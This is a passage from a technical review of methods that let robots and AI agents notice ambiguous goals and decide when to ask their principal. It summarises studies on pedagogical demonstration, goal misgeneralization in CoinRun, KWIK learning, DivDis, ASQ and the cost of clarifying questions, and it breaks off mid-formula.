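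In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or took away two points, which gave eight possible reward functions. All participants knew which colours were safe and earned points for their own route. Those in the showing group also earned the points of a learner who would watch them and then cross a different grid.

| Measure | Doing | Showing |
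|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of later steps on coloured tiles | 82% | 87% |
| Squares revisited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

"Later steps" are those after the person first reached a coloured tile. People who were showing went out of their way to step on safe colours, stayed on them when plain white tiles were available, and sometimes walked in loops. A robot that mistook such a route for ordinary behaviour and copied it would walk in loops too. People who were showing earned about as much for their own routes as the other group did.

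Ho and colleagues then gave the demonstrations to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumed that every demonstrator was just doing the task. Even so, it recovered the true rewards more accurately overall from people who were showing the task than from people who were just doing it. This held for simulated demonstrators too. The problem of unidentifiable rewards remains, but a demonstrator who deliberately steps on a safe tile can give information about the rewards that the shortest route would not.

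### Artificial teachers and learners

The participants in those experiments were people, and the learner was introduced only at the end. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) simulates both the teacher and the learner as robot arms, with three coloured blocks and 35 possible goals. Suppose the red and green blocks are close together and the teacher wants to show "blue next to green". Moving the blue block to the green one would also put it near the red one, so the goal could also be "blue next to red". A helpful teacher instead moves the green block to the blue one, away from the red.

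To train such a teacher, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues gave it an extra reward when it could infer its own goal from its movements. After each successful attempt, the teacher used Bayes' rule to find the goal that would have made its movements most likely, and it earned the reward if that matched its actual goal. The researchers then tested teachers on pairs of goals that a single movement could satisfy. An ordinary teacher's demonstrations for the two goals in a pair both achieved the same goals in 64% of 500 tests, compared with 9% for the teacher trained with the extra reward.

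A "pragmatic" learner trained with the same extra reward, and a "literal" learner trained without it. Both inferred the goal of a demonstration by working out which goal would have led them to move the same way. The table shows how often each learner inferred the right goal and how often it could reach the goals afterwards.

| Teacher and learner | Right goal, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goals reached, 100 per goal | Right goal, 1,000 per goal | Goals reached, 1,000 per goal |
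|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, literal | 30.9% | 50.2% | 75.3% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, pragmatic | 61.3% | 84.8% | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Helpful, literal | 49.6% | 62.7% | 80.0% | 94.5% |
| Helpful, pragmatic | 69.2% | 89.4% | 84.7% | 97.1% |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, changing the learner helped more than changing the teacher, and changing both worked best. With 1,000, changing the learner made little difference to goal inference when the teacher was ordinary. Even the best teacher-learner pair got about 15% of the goals wrong.

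It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to a person's home. The teacher and learner had the same kind of network and similar training, so each one's movements were a good guide to the other's, whereas a person's arm moves quite differently from a robot's. The teacher also told the learner whether each guess was right. None of the pairs mastered all 35 goals with fewer than 100 demonstrations per goal, and 100 per goal comes to 3,500, which no principal would provide.

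Training made the "pragmatic" learner's own movements for different goals easier to tell apart, which made it better at recognising the teacher's goals. The learner had no model of the teacher and did not try to detect whether the teacher was being helpful, so it was simpler than the word "pragmatic" suggests.

A second study, *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in language-guided goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022), used instructions instead of demonstrations and added a check on the learner's inference. The blocks are plain red, plain blue and striped blue, and the teacher can mention only one feature of each, so "put blue next to red" fits two goals, while "put striped next to red" fits only one. The learner infers a goal and restates it in its own words. The teacher works out which goal the restatement describes, and either confirms it or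 starts again with a new instruction.

When a restatement failed, the pragmatic learner became less likely to use that phrase for that goal. This also changed how it understood the teacher, because it interpreted instructions based on what it would have said itself. It gradually learned, for example, that one teacher preferred to mention colours and another textures. A literal learner kept making mistakes at a constant rate, but a pragmatic learner with a helpful teacher eventually stopped making them.

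Restating the goal helps only if the new words fit just one of the candidates. Suppose the teacher means the striped block and the learner has the plain blue one in mind. If the learner asks "blue next to red?", the teacher may take this to mean the striped block and confirm the wrong goal. A robot that asks "the blue mug?" in a kitchen with four blue mugs has the same problem. It would do better to mention the chip in the rim of the one it means.

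### Wrongly assuming that the principal is teaching

An agent that assumes the principal is teaching can draw stronger conclusions from an example, but they may be wrong if the principal was not teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows it may use the pavement but doesn't know whether it may use the grass. If both are allowed, a person who is just walking somewhere is equally likely to use either, while a person who is teaching would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed.

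Suppose the robot starts out thinking the grass is equally likely to be allowed or off limits, and the person stays on the pavement. The robot should now think the grass is off limits with a probability of two thirds if it assumes the person is just walking, but it will be certain if it assumes the person is teaching. Likewise, a robot might see one photograph of a blue mug and infer that anyone who would accept any mug would have included a red one. That inference would be wrong if the principal had just photographed the first mug they saw.

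Milli and Dragan proved that this is the more costly mistake. Call a principal who is just doing the task H₀ and one who is teaching H₁. A literal robot, R₀, assumes the first kind of principal, and R₁ assumes the second. U is the payoff that robot and principal share, such as the accuracy of the robot's guess. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The proof has one step for each inequality. R₁ is by definition the best robot for H₁, the principal who teaches, so it does at least as well with H₁ as R₀ does. Teaching is meant to help a literal robot, so R₀ does at least as well with H₁ as with H₀. R₀ is the best robot for H₀, who is just doing the task, so R₁ can't do better than R₀ with H₀. Of the four pairings, the robot that expects teaching therefore has the best result with H₁ and the worst with H₀, and the literal robot falls in between with either principal. This order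 holds for any task with a shared payoff, as long as the principal's attempts to teach don't make things worse, but the proof doesn't show how large the differences are.

They then tested the ranking on the coloured-tile demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected. As the theorem predicts, a robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than a literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the robot that expected teaching when people had been asked to teach, which is the opposite of what the theorem predicts. That difference was not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that expecting teaching brought no benefit, even when people were trying to teach.

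In simulations with artificial teachers who followed the model exactly, the robot that expected teaching did better than the literal robot, so the problem must be how real people depart from the model. Some of them may not have been teaching. Milli and Dragan found that the teaching model better described only 70.0% of the people in the teaching group, while the literal model better described 89.7% of the other group. When they simulated a population in which 70% taught, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell by about ten points, to 90%, and the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. The literal robot would still have been less accurate after that drop, so people must also have differed from the model in ways that the researchers did not identify.

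A model that mixed teaching and doing predicted people's demonstrations much better than either model alone, but a robot that used the mixture inferred the rewards no more accurately. Milli and Dragan use a small example to explain how this can happen, with two possible goals and three possible demonstrations. Only the middle demonstration can come from either goal. In their data, it came from the first goal once and from the second goal twice.

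The first model predicts exactly how often each goal leads to each demonstration in the data. For this model, the middle demonstration is equally good evidence for both goals, so it gives the right goal a probability of 1/2 each time. The second model wrongly predicts that the second goal usually leads to the middle demonstration, so it gives that goal a higher probability, and that goal was right two times out of three. The joint probability of the three correct answers is 0.148 under the second model and 0.125 under the first.

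The example depends on a second error in both models, which assume that the two goals are equally common even though the second goal accounts for six of the nine demonstrations. The second model's other mistake happens to offset this one. With the right prior, the first model would do just as well on the middle demonstration. Developers should therefore test whether an agent recovers people's goals, since an agent that predicts people's actions well may still get their goals wrong.

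Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of having them guess how much a person is trying to teach them. A simple, literal robot may be easier to teach because the principal can better predict what it will conclude from a photograph and choose photographs accordingly.

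## How can an agent notice that more than one candidate fits?

An agent has to look for rival candidates, because success in training doesn't reveal them. The Bayesian calculations in the previous section started from a list of candidates, but a trained network usually has only one rule. If training is ambiguous in the sense of *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an agent with the wrong goal can still perform perfectly in training. Researchers have tried training several rules that disagree with each other, watching for unfamiliar situations, and checking demonstrations for signs that the demonstrator neglected something.

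### The tank story

*Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, introduces the problem with an old fable about a neural network trained to detect enemy tanks hiding in a forest. All the photographs with tanks came from sunny days and all those without came from cloudy days, so the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that the tank story probably never happened, so it is not evidence of anything. *Detecting Tanks* quotes a version from 1992 that already calls it a legend. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) retells a version in which the network has to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. It adds a similar story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory trained a classifier to recognise bugs on microscope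 slides. The laboratory had prepared the slides for different bugs on different days, and the classifier had learned to tell the bugs apart by the size of the air bubbles. A similar problem is documented in medicine. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors use to treat it, so a network can learn to detect the drain and miss untreated patients.

A person who looked at the tank photographs might ask whether the user meant tanks, sunny days or bright pictures. Many learning programs can also ask for help, but they usually ask about the cases nearest the edge of the rule they already have. Arbital explains why this may not work. Brightness is a simple rule, so the network would probably learn it first. It would then be least certain about pictures of medium brightness, and might show the user random pixels at that level. The user, seeing no tanks, would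 label them all "not a tank". The network would learn that only very bright pictures count, without ever testing whether tanks matter. Similarly, a robot that had settled on "anything blue" might hold up a turquoise bowl and take the principal's "no" to mean that turquoise isn't blue enough.

Arbital suggests ways to check whether another concept also fits the examples. One is to generate random examples of the concept the network has learned and test whether a second program can tell them from the real ones. If it can, the real examples have something else in common. Another is to block the learned concept and train again to see whether the network finds a new one. The page reports no tests of these methods.

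A commenter on the page objects that a moderately sophisticated system could predict what people would say about a new picture, so the hard part may be getting it to ask. Some later evidence supports this. In the tests described earlier, GPT-4o often mentioned several possible referents in its reasoning, then answered as if there were only one. A reply to the comment points out that a system can't rely on such predictions while it is still learning, by the same methods, what a "user" is and what a user wants.

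### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

Taylor and colleagues call the problem inductive ambiguity identification, one of eight topics in a research agenda they wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They wanted methods that detect when the training data don't settle a new case and that consult the user only when necessary.

They found limits in the existing methods. A Bayesian classifier could become uncertain about a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, but only if someone had included a variable for whether brightness matters. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one, say, 95% of the time, so an ambiguous case tends to get more than one label. That guarantee depends on new cases resembling the old ones, which isn't true of a case where the candidates give different answers.

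"Knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning does not make this assumption. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines it as a kind of game. An adversary picks the true rule from a known set of rules, and then picks the cases one by one. For each case, the learner either gives an answer or outputs "I don't know" and receives the correct label. A single answer that is wrong by more than ε loses the game, and the probability of losing must be at most δ. There must also be a limit on how often the learner can answer "I don't know".

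The simplest method works for any finite set of rules H, as long as the labels are correct. The learner keeps every rule that fits what it has seen so far. If the remaining rules all agree on a new case, it gives that answer. If they disagree, it outputs "I don't know", gets the label and deletes the rules that were wrong. Each "I don't know" removes at least one rule, so the learner can output it at most |H| − 1 times.

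The photograph of the blue mug has four candidate goals: that very mug, any blue mug, any mug and anything blue. If a robot using this method comes across a white mug, it asks the principal about it, because only "any mug" includes it. If the principal says yes, the goal is "any mug" and the robot needs no more questions. If the answer is no, the robot may have to ask about a blue bowl, and then about another blue mug, but it never needs more than three questions.

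A KWIK learner can also determine an answer without having found the right rule. Li and colleagues describe a traveller choosing between three routes, where the cost of each stretch depends on unknown weights. The traveller takes the middle route, which costs 13. An ordinary method might then fit a plausible set of weights and estimate that both of the other routes cost 14, so the traveller would keep taking the middle route and never discover that the top one costs 12. A KWIK learner works out that the bottom route costs more than the middle one under every set of weights consistent with the trip, but that the top route's cost is still undetermined. It therefore tries the top route next.

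Avoiding mistakes altogether can require a lot of questions. If the principal's answers vary, like tosses of a weighted coin, the learner has to estimate how often they would say yes. The number of answers it needs is

(1/2ε²) ln(2/δ),

which comes to 185 for an estimate that is within 0.1 with 95% confidence, and that is for a single kind of object. Rules that combine several conditions, such as "blue, clean and unchipped", can also be expensive. With n yes-or-no features, a learner that guesses "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need a number of questions that grows like 2 to the power n/2. For 20 features, that is 21 mistakes against roughly 1,000 questions. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, study learners in between, which may make some mistakes in return for asking less.

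The guarantee also requires the true rule to be in the set. If the principal wants any mug without a chip, and no candidate mentions chips, the robot will settle on "any mug" and confidently bring a chipped one. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) calls this one of the main problems with KWIK learning, because the real world is too complicated to be among an agent's hypotheses. It proposes a weaker condition, a "grain of truth". If P is the right prior over rules and Q is the agent's, then for some number k and every rule f,

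Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k.

The agent can then be wrong about the probabilities, as long as it gives some weight to every rule that might be true. In 2017, MIRI had only early results for this approach.

KWIK learning therefore explains what to do with rival candidates but not how to find them. If the tank classifier's candidates were only different levels of brightness, the classifier would ask about grey pictures, as Arbital describes.

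### Training rules that disagree

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents DivDis, a method that makes a network produce the competing candidates itself. In its example, the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a network could sort them by animal or by background. DivDis also uses unlabelled pictures from the new situation, some of which show a cow on sand.

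The network has several heads, which share most of its layers but give separate answers. Training minimises

Σ L_label(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ L_reg(fᵢ),

where fᵢ is head i and the two λs set the importance of the last two terms. L_label penalises each head for its errors on the labelled pictures. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures:

L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = D_KL(p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ)).

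Here ŷᵢ is the answer from head i, and D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The mutual information is zero when one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. L_reg keeps each head's overall mix of answers close to an expected mix, so that a head can't classify every unlabelled picture as a camel.

Rewarding disagreement directly would be simpler, but it could fail. The second head could use the background, just as the first does, and disagree on every unlabelled picture by reversing the first head's answer.

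Once the heads differ, DivDis finds the unlabelled pictures on which they disagree most. A person labels a few of these, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. A person can also choose a head without labelling anything, by looking at maps that show which part of a picture each head relies on.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures that earlier researchers had made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. The labelled pictures showed only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The table gives each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

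| Method | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0% |
| Two networks trained separately | 34.8% |
| The same two networks, keeping the better one | 36.0% |
| Guessing | 50.0% |
| DivDis, two heads and 16 labels | 82.4% |

Training two networks separately did not help much, because each tends to learn the simplest pattern. This suggests that training more copies is an unreliable way to find rival candidates, although Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the random seed could change which colour channel an agent used. DivDis also needed few labels, doing better with four than two other methods did with 128. One label was enough to choose the better head in an artificial task that joined a picture of a digit to a picture of a vehicle.

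The gain was much smaller on the chest X-rays. Lee and colleagues measured how often a classifier ranked a patient with a collapsed lung above one without. For patients with no drain, the rate rose from 71.7% under ordinary training to 73.7% with DivDis. It hardly changed for patients with a drain.

DivDis can also miss a candidate if it has too few heads, or if the candidate is hard to learn. In another test, each picture combined four small images, any of which was enough to predict the label. With four heads, the best accuracy for each pattern was 99.4%, 75.1%, 66.1% and 53.4%. Guessing would give 50%, so the network had barely found the fourth pattern.

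*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) compared DivDis with D-BAT, a similar method that trains its rules one after another. Neither was best in every case, and the results depended heavily on how often the rival features went together in the unlabelled data. This matters for DivDis because its loss penalises mutual information between the rules' answers. Suppose half the objects in a kitchen are mugs, half are blue, and the two properties are independent. "Is it a mug?" and "is it blue?" then have zero mutual information, so DivDis can find both rules. But in the kitchen with only a white mug and a blue bowl, the answers are always opposite, so their mutual information is one bit, the highest possible for two yes-or-no answers. The loss therefore penalises the pair of rules that the robot needs.

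### Two reward functions in CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to rewards in *CoinRun*. Their agent first trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, recording the first 50 steps of each and receiving no rewards. An algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) compared these recordings with the training data and produced two possible reward functions, one matching going right and the other getting the coin.

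Armstrong and colleagues used the two reward functions in two ways. A cautious version of the agent maximised the average of the two, without asking anything. The other version showed a person two game images, each scoring highly under one of the functions, and the person picked the right image. This agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, with the chosen function as its reward. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels.

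| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, cautious version | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one answer | 71.70% |

An agent that just moves right picks up the coin by accident in 55.50% of levels, so the other scores should be compared with that baseline. The standard agent scored 3.63 points above it, perhaps because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava, and the ACE agent with one answer scored 16.20 points above it. Some of the ACE agent's gain may come from its extra practice in the new levels, but it also behaved as though it was after the coin. In one level, the standard agent jumped over the coin and kept jumping against the end wall, while the ACE agent turned back for it.

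ACE is proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues do not explain how it finds the second reward function, so it is hard to predict where else it would work. CoinRun is also an easy case, because one of the two functions was the intended one. Langosco and colleagues had found that "go right" and "go to the wall" were separate candidates in this game. Merging them did no harm, since the designers wanted neither, but in another task the intended goal could be the one left out.

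### Asking for help when uncertain

An agent can also keep its single goal and ask for help when something seems wrong, an approach that Abdel Sadek and colleagues also mention. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a standard CoinRun agent. Whenever the agent asked for help, a mentor agent trained with the coin in random places chose the next move.

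Trinh and colleagues first tried five triggers based on how sure the agent was of its next move. For example, the agent might ask whenever the probability of its preferred move was lower than it had been in 80% of training steps. They varied the thresholds and compared the triggers over 1,000 levels at equal rates of asking. All five helped the agent get the coin more often, even when it asked very rarely.

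But the agent mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of the level, even though the coin's position was the difference from training. These triggers measure doubt about the next move, and an agent whose only goal is to go right has little doubt until it can go no further.

The researchers then used an anomaly detector, a program that learns what observations look like in training and measures how much a new one differs. It barely outperformed the earlier triggers on the raw game images, perhaps because the coin takes up only a few pixels. It did better on the last hidden layer of the agent's network. The agent now asked throughout the level, but its requests seemed unrelated to the coin.

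Asking for help at random, with the same probability at every step, worked significantly better than the triggers based on the agent's next move and about as well as the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work because some come early, before the agent has passed the coin. The improvement over getting no help therefore shows that the mentor was useful, but not that the agent could tell when it needed help.

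Two programs were trained on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask, as a test of how much better a trigger could be. Both did much better than any of the earlier triggers. The one given the game images asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's last hidden layer asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges, where coins often lay.

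Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. This would make sense, because going right had always been enough to collect the reward in training, so the network didn't have to represent the coin. If so, no measure of uncertainty that relies on that network could detect that the coin was misplaced. But the evidence is indirect, and the coin did have some influence on Langosco and colleagues' agents. A network could also represent the coin in its early layers and lose that information before the last one.

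### Unimportant or merely neglected

A robot given several demonstrations can look for ambiguity in how much they vary. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. The distance may not matter, or it may matter and the person was busy watching the cup.

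Their method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), starts with a list of features, such as the distance to the laptop and the tilt of the cup. The probability that the person demonstrates a route τ is

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)).

φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along the route, θᵢ is how much the person values it, and βᵢ is how carefully they attended to it. The demonstrations depend only on the product of βᵢ and θᵢ. If that product is close to zero, they cannot show whether the person doesn't care or wasn't paying attention.

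They can show that the problem exists, because people keep a feature steadier when they attend to it. For each feature, the robot calculates the variance across n demonstrations,

σᵢ² = (1/(n − 1)) Σ (φᵢ(τⱼ) − φ̄ᵢ)²,

where φ̄ᵢ is the average. Some features naturally vary more than others, so Merker and colleagues first simulated demonstrators who attended to each feature and demonstrators who ignored it, and recorded how much the feature varied in each case. The robot then compares the real variance with both sets. If the observed variance is five times as likely for a demonstrator who ignores the laptop, and both cases were equally likely beforehand, there is an 83% chance that the person was not attending to it.

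The robot does this for every possible set of neglected features and picks the most probable set. With four features there are 16 sets, and with eight there are 256, so the list of features has to be short. A language model, GPT-5.2, shortens it by judging whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task. The robot then says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. It gives more weight to the features it named when learning from the new demonstrations, and to the other features when learning from the original ones.

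Merker and colleagues tested ASQ on a simulated robot arm, in a task with four relevant features. The simulated person gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of the features, then up to five more in response to the robot's requests. ASQ generally learned the person's preferences faster than asking about random features did, and it did nearly as well as a version that was told which features the person had neglected. It kept its advantage when the researchers added four irrelevant objects, such as a fork and an apple. These conditions favoured ASQ, because the simulated people behaved just like those the robot had used to calibrate its variance test.

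In a study with a real robot arm, 12 participants gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks under each of three conditions. Depending on the condition, the robot asked for demonstrations without comment, first showed the route it currently preferred, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers then measured how the new demonstrations changed the quality of the routes the robot would choose, as a share of the range between the worst and best available.

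| The robot's request | Average change |
|---|---|
| No comment | −0.018 |
| Shows its current route | −0.016 |
| Names the feature | +0.021 |

Only naming the feature led to an improvement, which was small and depended on the extra weight the robot gave to that feature. Without that weighting, the demonstrations in the third condition also made the robot slightly worse (−0.017). When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the results no longer differed significantly. Naming the feature seems to help largely because it tells the robot what people were attending to. It also affected what they attended to, since most participants said they had emphasised the named feature, whereas those who watched the robot's route often misidentified the problem. Participants did not find the work significantly easier, and five preferred one of the two more informative requests while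 five preferred the other.

The study did not test whether the robot could detect neglect in real people, because the researchers made sure it always named the right feature. It also did not test whether the robot could tell neglect from indifference. Participants had been told that all four features mattered, so nobody was indifferent to the laptop. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters, and request demonstrations only if it does.

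The language model's filter could also remove the feature that a particular principal cares about, because the model is prompted to consider a typical person and to reject a feature if its importance is unclear. If a principal wanted the robot to keep away from an heirloom bowl, the robot would probably never ask about it.

### What the methods need

Each of these methods depends on something that an agent may not have.

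| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KWIK learning | A set of candidates that includes the right one | Anything outside the set |
| DivDis | Unlabelled cases in which the rival features vary separately | Patterns that are hard to learn, or that outnumber the heads |
| ACE | Recordings of the new situation | A third reward function |
| Triggers based on the agent's network | A network that represents whatever has changed | Anything that training taught the network to ignore |
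| ASQ | Several demonstrations and a short list of features | Features that are missing from the list or that the filter removes |

Unlabelled data should be the easiest of these for a household robot to get, since it can look round the kitchen before it acts. But the robot has far fewer labelled examples than these methods used. The bird classifier was trained on thousands of pictures, which eliminated most of the rules it could otherwise have learned. A single photograph of a mug eliminates very few, so two heads trained on it could differ over the lighting or the table and never separate "any mug" from "anything blue". ASQ cannot start from a single demonstration, because its variance formula would divide by zero.

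With so few examples, the robot would have to draw its candidates from general knowledge of what people want. A language model could list them from the photograph, and the robot could then use the KWIK rule and ask whenever the remaining candidates disagreed about an object. None of these studies tested that combination. It would have the same weakness as ASQ's filter, since a list of what people typically want from a photograph of a mug may omit the goal of a principal who wants something unusual.

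## When is a question worth its cost, and which question should it be?

A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the robot does and avoiding the possible mistake is worth more than the principal's time. A robot that asked whenever its candidates disagreed would interrupt the principal over every small doubt. With a few simplifying assumptions, the robot can work out whether a question meets both conditions.

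### The ask-or-act rule

Suppose the right choice earns 1, a wrong one costs L and a question costs c. The agent's best candidate has probability p. If the agent acts now, it can expect

p − (1 − p)L.

If it asks a question that settles the matter, it will always choose correctly but has to pay for the question, so it gets 1 − c. Asking is better when 1 − c is larger than p − (1 − p)L, which simplifies to

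(1 − p)(1 + L) > c.

The left side is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the difference in value between a right choice and a wrong one. With c = 0.1 and L = 1, the agent should ask whenever p is below 0.95. With L = 9, the threshold rises to 0.99. In the earlier example of the surgeon's vials, L is so large that almost any doubt justifies a question.

L can also be negative, because the wrong mug may still be of some use. If it is worth half as much as the right one, L is −0.5 and the robot should ask only when p is below 0.8. If any mug would do equally well, L is −1, so the left side is zero and no question is worth asking.

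The rule assumes that the answer is always right. Suppose there are two candidates and the principal's answer is right with probability r, whichever of them is the intended one. An agent that follows the answer chooses correctly with probability r instead of 1, so it should ask when

(r − p)(1 + L) > c.

If answers are right 90% of the time, the confidence below which the robot should ask falls from 0.95 to 0.85 for L = 1 and from 0.99 to 0.89 for L = 9. A robot that is already 95% sure should not ask, however bad a mistake would be, because it would keep its own guess even if the answer contradicted it.

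### Conversation as a series of decisions

Paek and Horvitz (2000), in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, applied this kind of reasoning to spoken dialogue. One of their prototypes acted as a front-desk receptionist at Microsoft. It estimated how likely each possible visitor goal was and took the action with the highest expected utility, such as providing a service or asking a question. When a visitor asked to see Fred Smith and added "Can you contact him?", the speech recogniser transcribed the addition as "way you contact in". The rest of the sentence still made a visit by far the most likely goal, so the system offered to call Fred Smith without asking the visitor to repeat anything.

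The prototype also had to identify the source of its uncertainty. The visitor might be talking to somebody else, the prototype might have misheard the words, or the words might be clear but the goal uncertain. Each problem calls for a different question. Likewise, a robot with a blurred photograph of a mug should ask for a better photograph before it asks whether the colour matters.

Many questions only narrow down the candidates. To value such a question, Paek and Horvitz find the best action the system could take after each possible answer, then average the expected utilities of those actions, weighted by how likely each answer is. The value of the information is how much this average exceeds the expected utility of acting now. A full calculation would have to cover every possible sequence of questions, so they look only one question ahead, which earlier research had found to be a reasonable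 approximation.

Looking only one question ahead can fail when no single question is enough. Suppose a principal wants one of eleven mugs, one of which has a probability of 60% and the other ten 4% each. A yes-or-no question splits the mugs into two groups, and if the robot then picks the likeliest mug in the remaining group, its chance of being right rises to 64% at most. With L = 1, that increase is worth 0.04 × 2 = 0.08, less than the 0.1 the question costs, so a robot that looks one question ahead would guess. But it could ask whether the likeliest mug is the right one and, if the answer is no, find the right one with at most four more questions. The expected cost is at most 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.26, which is less than the 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 that certainty is worth. For this kind of reason, the conversational system in *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) judges each proposed question or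 commitment by its long-term effect.

### A game with a price on questions

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, tested whether a language model asks questions when doing so raises its expected score. They built a game from SIMMC 2.1, a collection of shopping dialogues. A customer says something like "What size is that jacket?", and the model has to name the item the customer means. It gets a list of the items that match the request, with their brands, prices, sizes and positions but not their colours. It can ask about up to three attributes, and a scripted customer always answers truthfully. A right answer adds 1 to the score, a wrong one subtracts 1 and each question subtracts 0.1, so this is the rule above with L = 1.

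Under this scoring, a question that separates two equally likely items is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, ten times the penalty for asking it. The model should therefore nearly always ask until one item remains, and never ask when the list starts with only one. The table shows how several policies did on 2,483 cases, 69% of which were clear from the start. All of the policies use the same language model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters.

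| Policy | Named the right item | Questions per case | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 79.2% | 0 | 0.584 |
| Untrained, left to itself | 78.2% | 0.79 | 0.486 |
| Asks if its confidence is below 0.6 | 84.5% | 0.44 | 0.646 |
| Always asks once | 89.2% | 1.00 | 0.684 |
| Trained to imitate an oracle | 99.0% | 0.43 | 0.938 |
| BACE | 99.2% | 0.43 | 0.940 |

With a prompt that described it only as a shopping assistant, the model asked something in 51.9% of the clear cases and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. It earned less than a policy that never asked. The model wasn't told that it had to identify an item or that asking reduced what it earned, and most of its questions were offers to add something to the customer's basket. The scoring was also crude. When one reply gave the price of some jeans and offered to add them to the basket, the program counted it as a question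 about price, although the model had already assumed which jeans the customer meant. The result therefore shows that the model's default behavior doesn't suit this game, but it doesn't measure how well the model can judge whether a question is worth the penalty.

The policy with a confidence threshold never asked a question in clear cases, but it also failed to ask in 40% of the ambiguous ones. If its confidence scores were real probabilities, the threshold of 0.6 was far too low, since the rule gives 0.95 for these payoffs. A policy that always asked one question did better.

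The model needed far fewer training cases to learn whether to ask than to learn what to ask and when to stop. The oracle in the table knows which item the customer means and repeatedly asks about the attribute that best divides the remaining items. Training on 150 of the oracle's cases taught the model which cases needed a question. But on a sample of cases that needed two or more questions, that model named the right item only 33% of the time, compared with 88% after training on nearly 30,000 cases.

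The second trained system, BACE, freezes the model that learned from the oracle. At each turn, the frozen model writes a question and an answer, and a small chooser picks one of them. The chooser learns from rewards alone, whereas the oracle must be given the right item at every step. In over 99% of its decisions, the chooser followed the policy described above and asked as long as more than one item remained. Two other reinforcement learning methods made the same starting model slightly worse, mainly because they led it to stop asking too early.

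The biggest simplification is that Khebour and Krishnaswamy gave the model the list of candidates. In a clear case the list had one item, so its length showed whether a question was necessary. A robot with a photograph of a mug would have to make the list itself. The game is also weak evidence of how models weigh the penalty for asking against the risk of a mistake, because the penalty was so small that it hardly ever changed the right decision.

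### Setting the threshold from past cases

The ask-or-act rule needs a probability that the agent can trust, and a language model's confidence may not be reliable. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system for robots that avoids this problem by checking the model's confidence against past cases. It uses conformal prediction, the method from the previous section that gives a set of possible answers instead of one.

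In the paper's main example, someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model writes four possible actions, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here". The model gives each letter a probability, and the robot keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

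The threshold comes from a calibration set, a collection of example scenarios in which a person has marked the right option. For each scenario i, the system calculates

κᵢ = 1 − (the probability the model gave to the right option),

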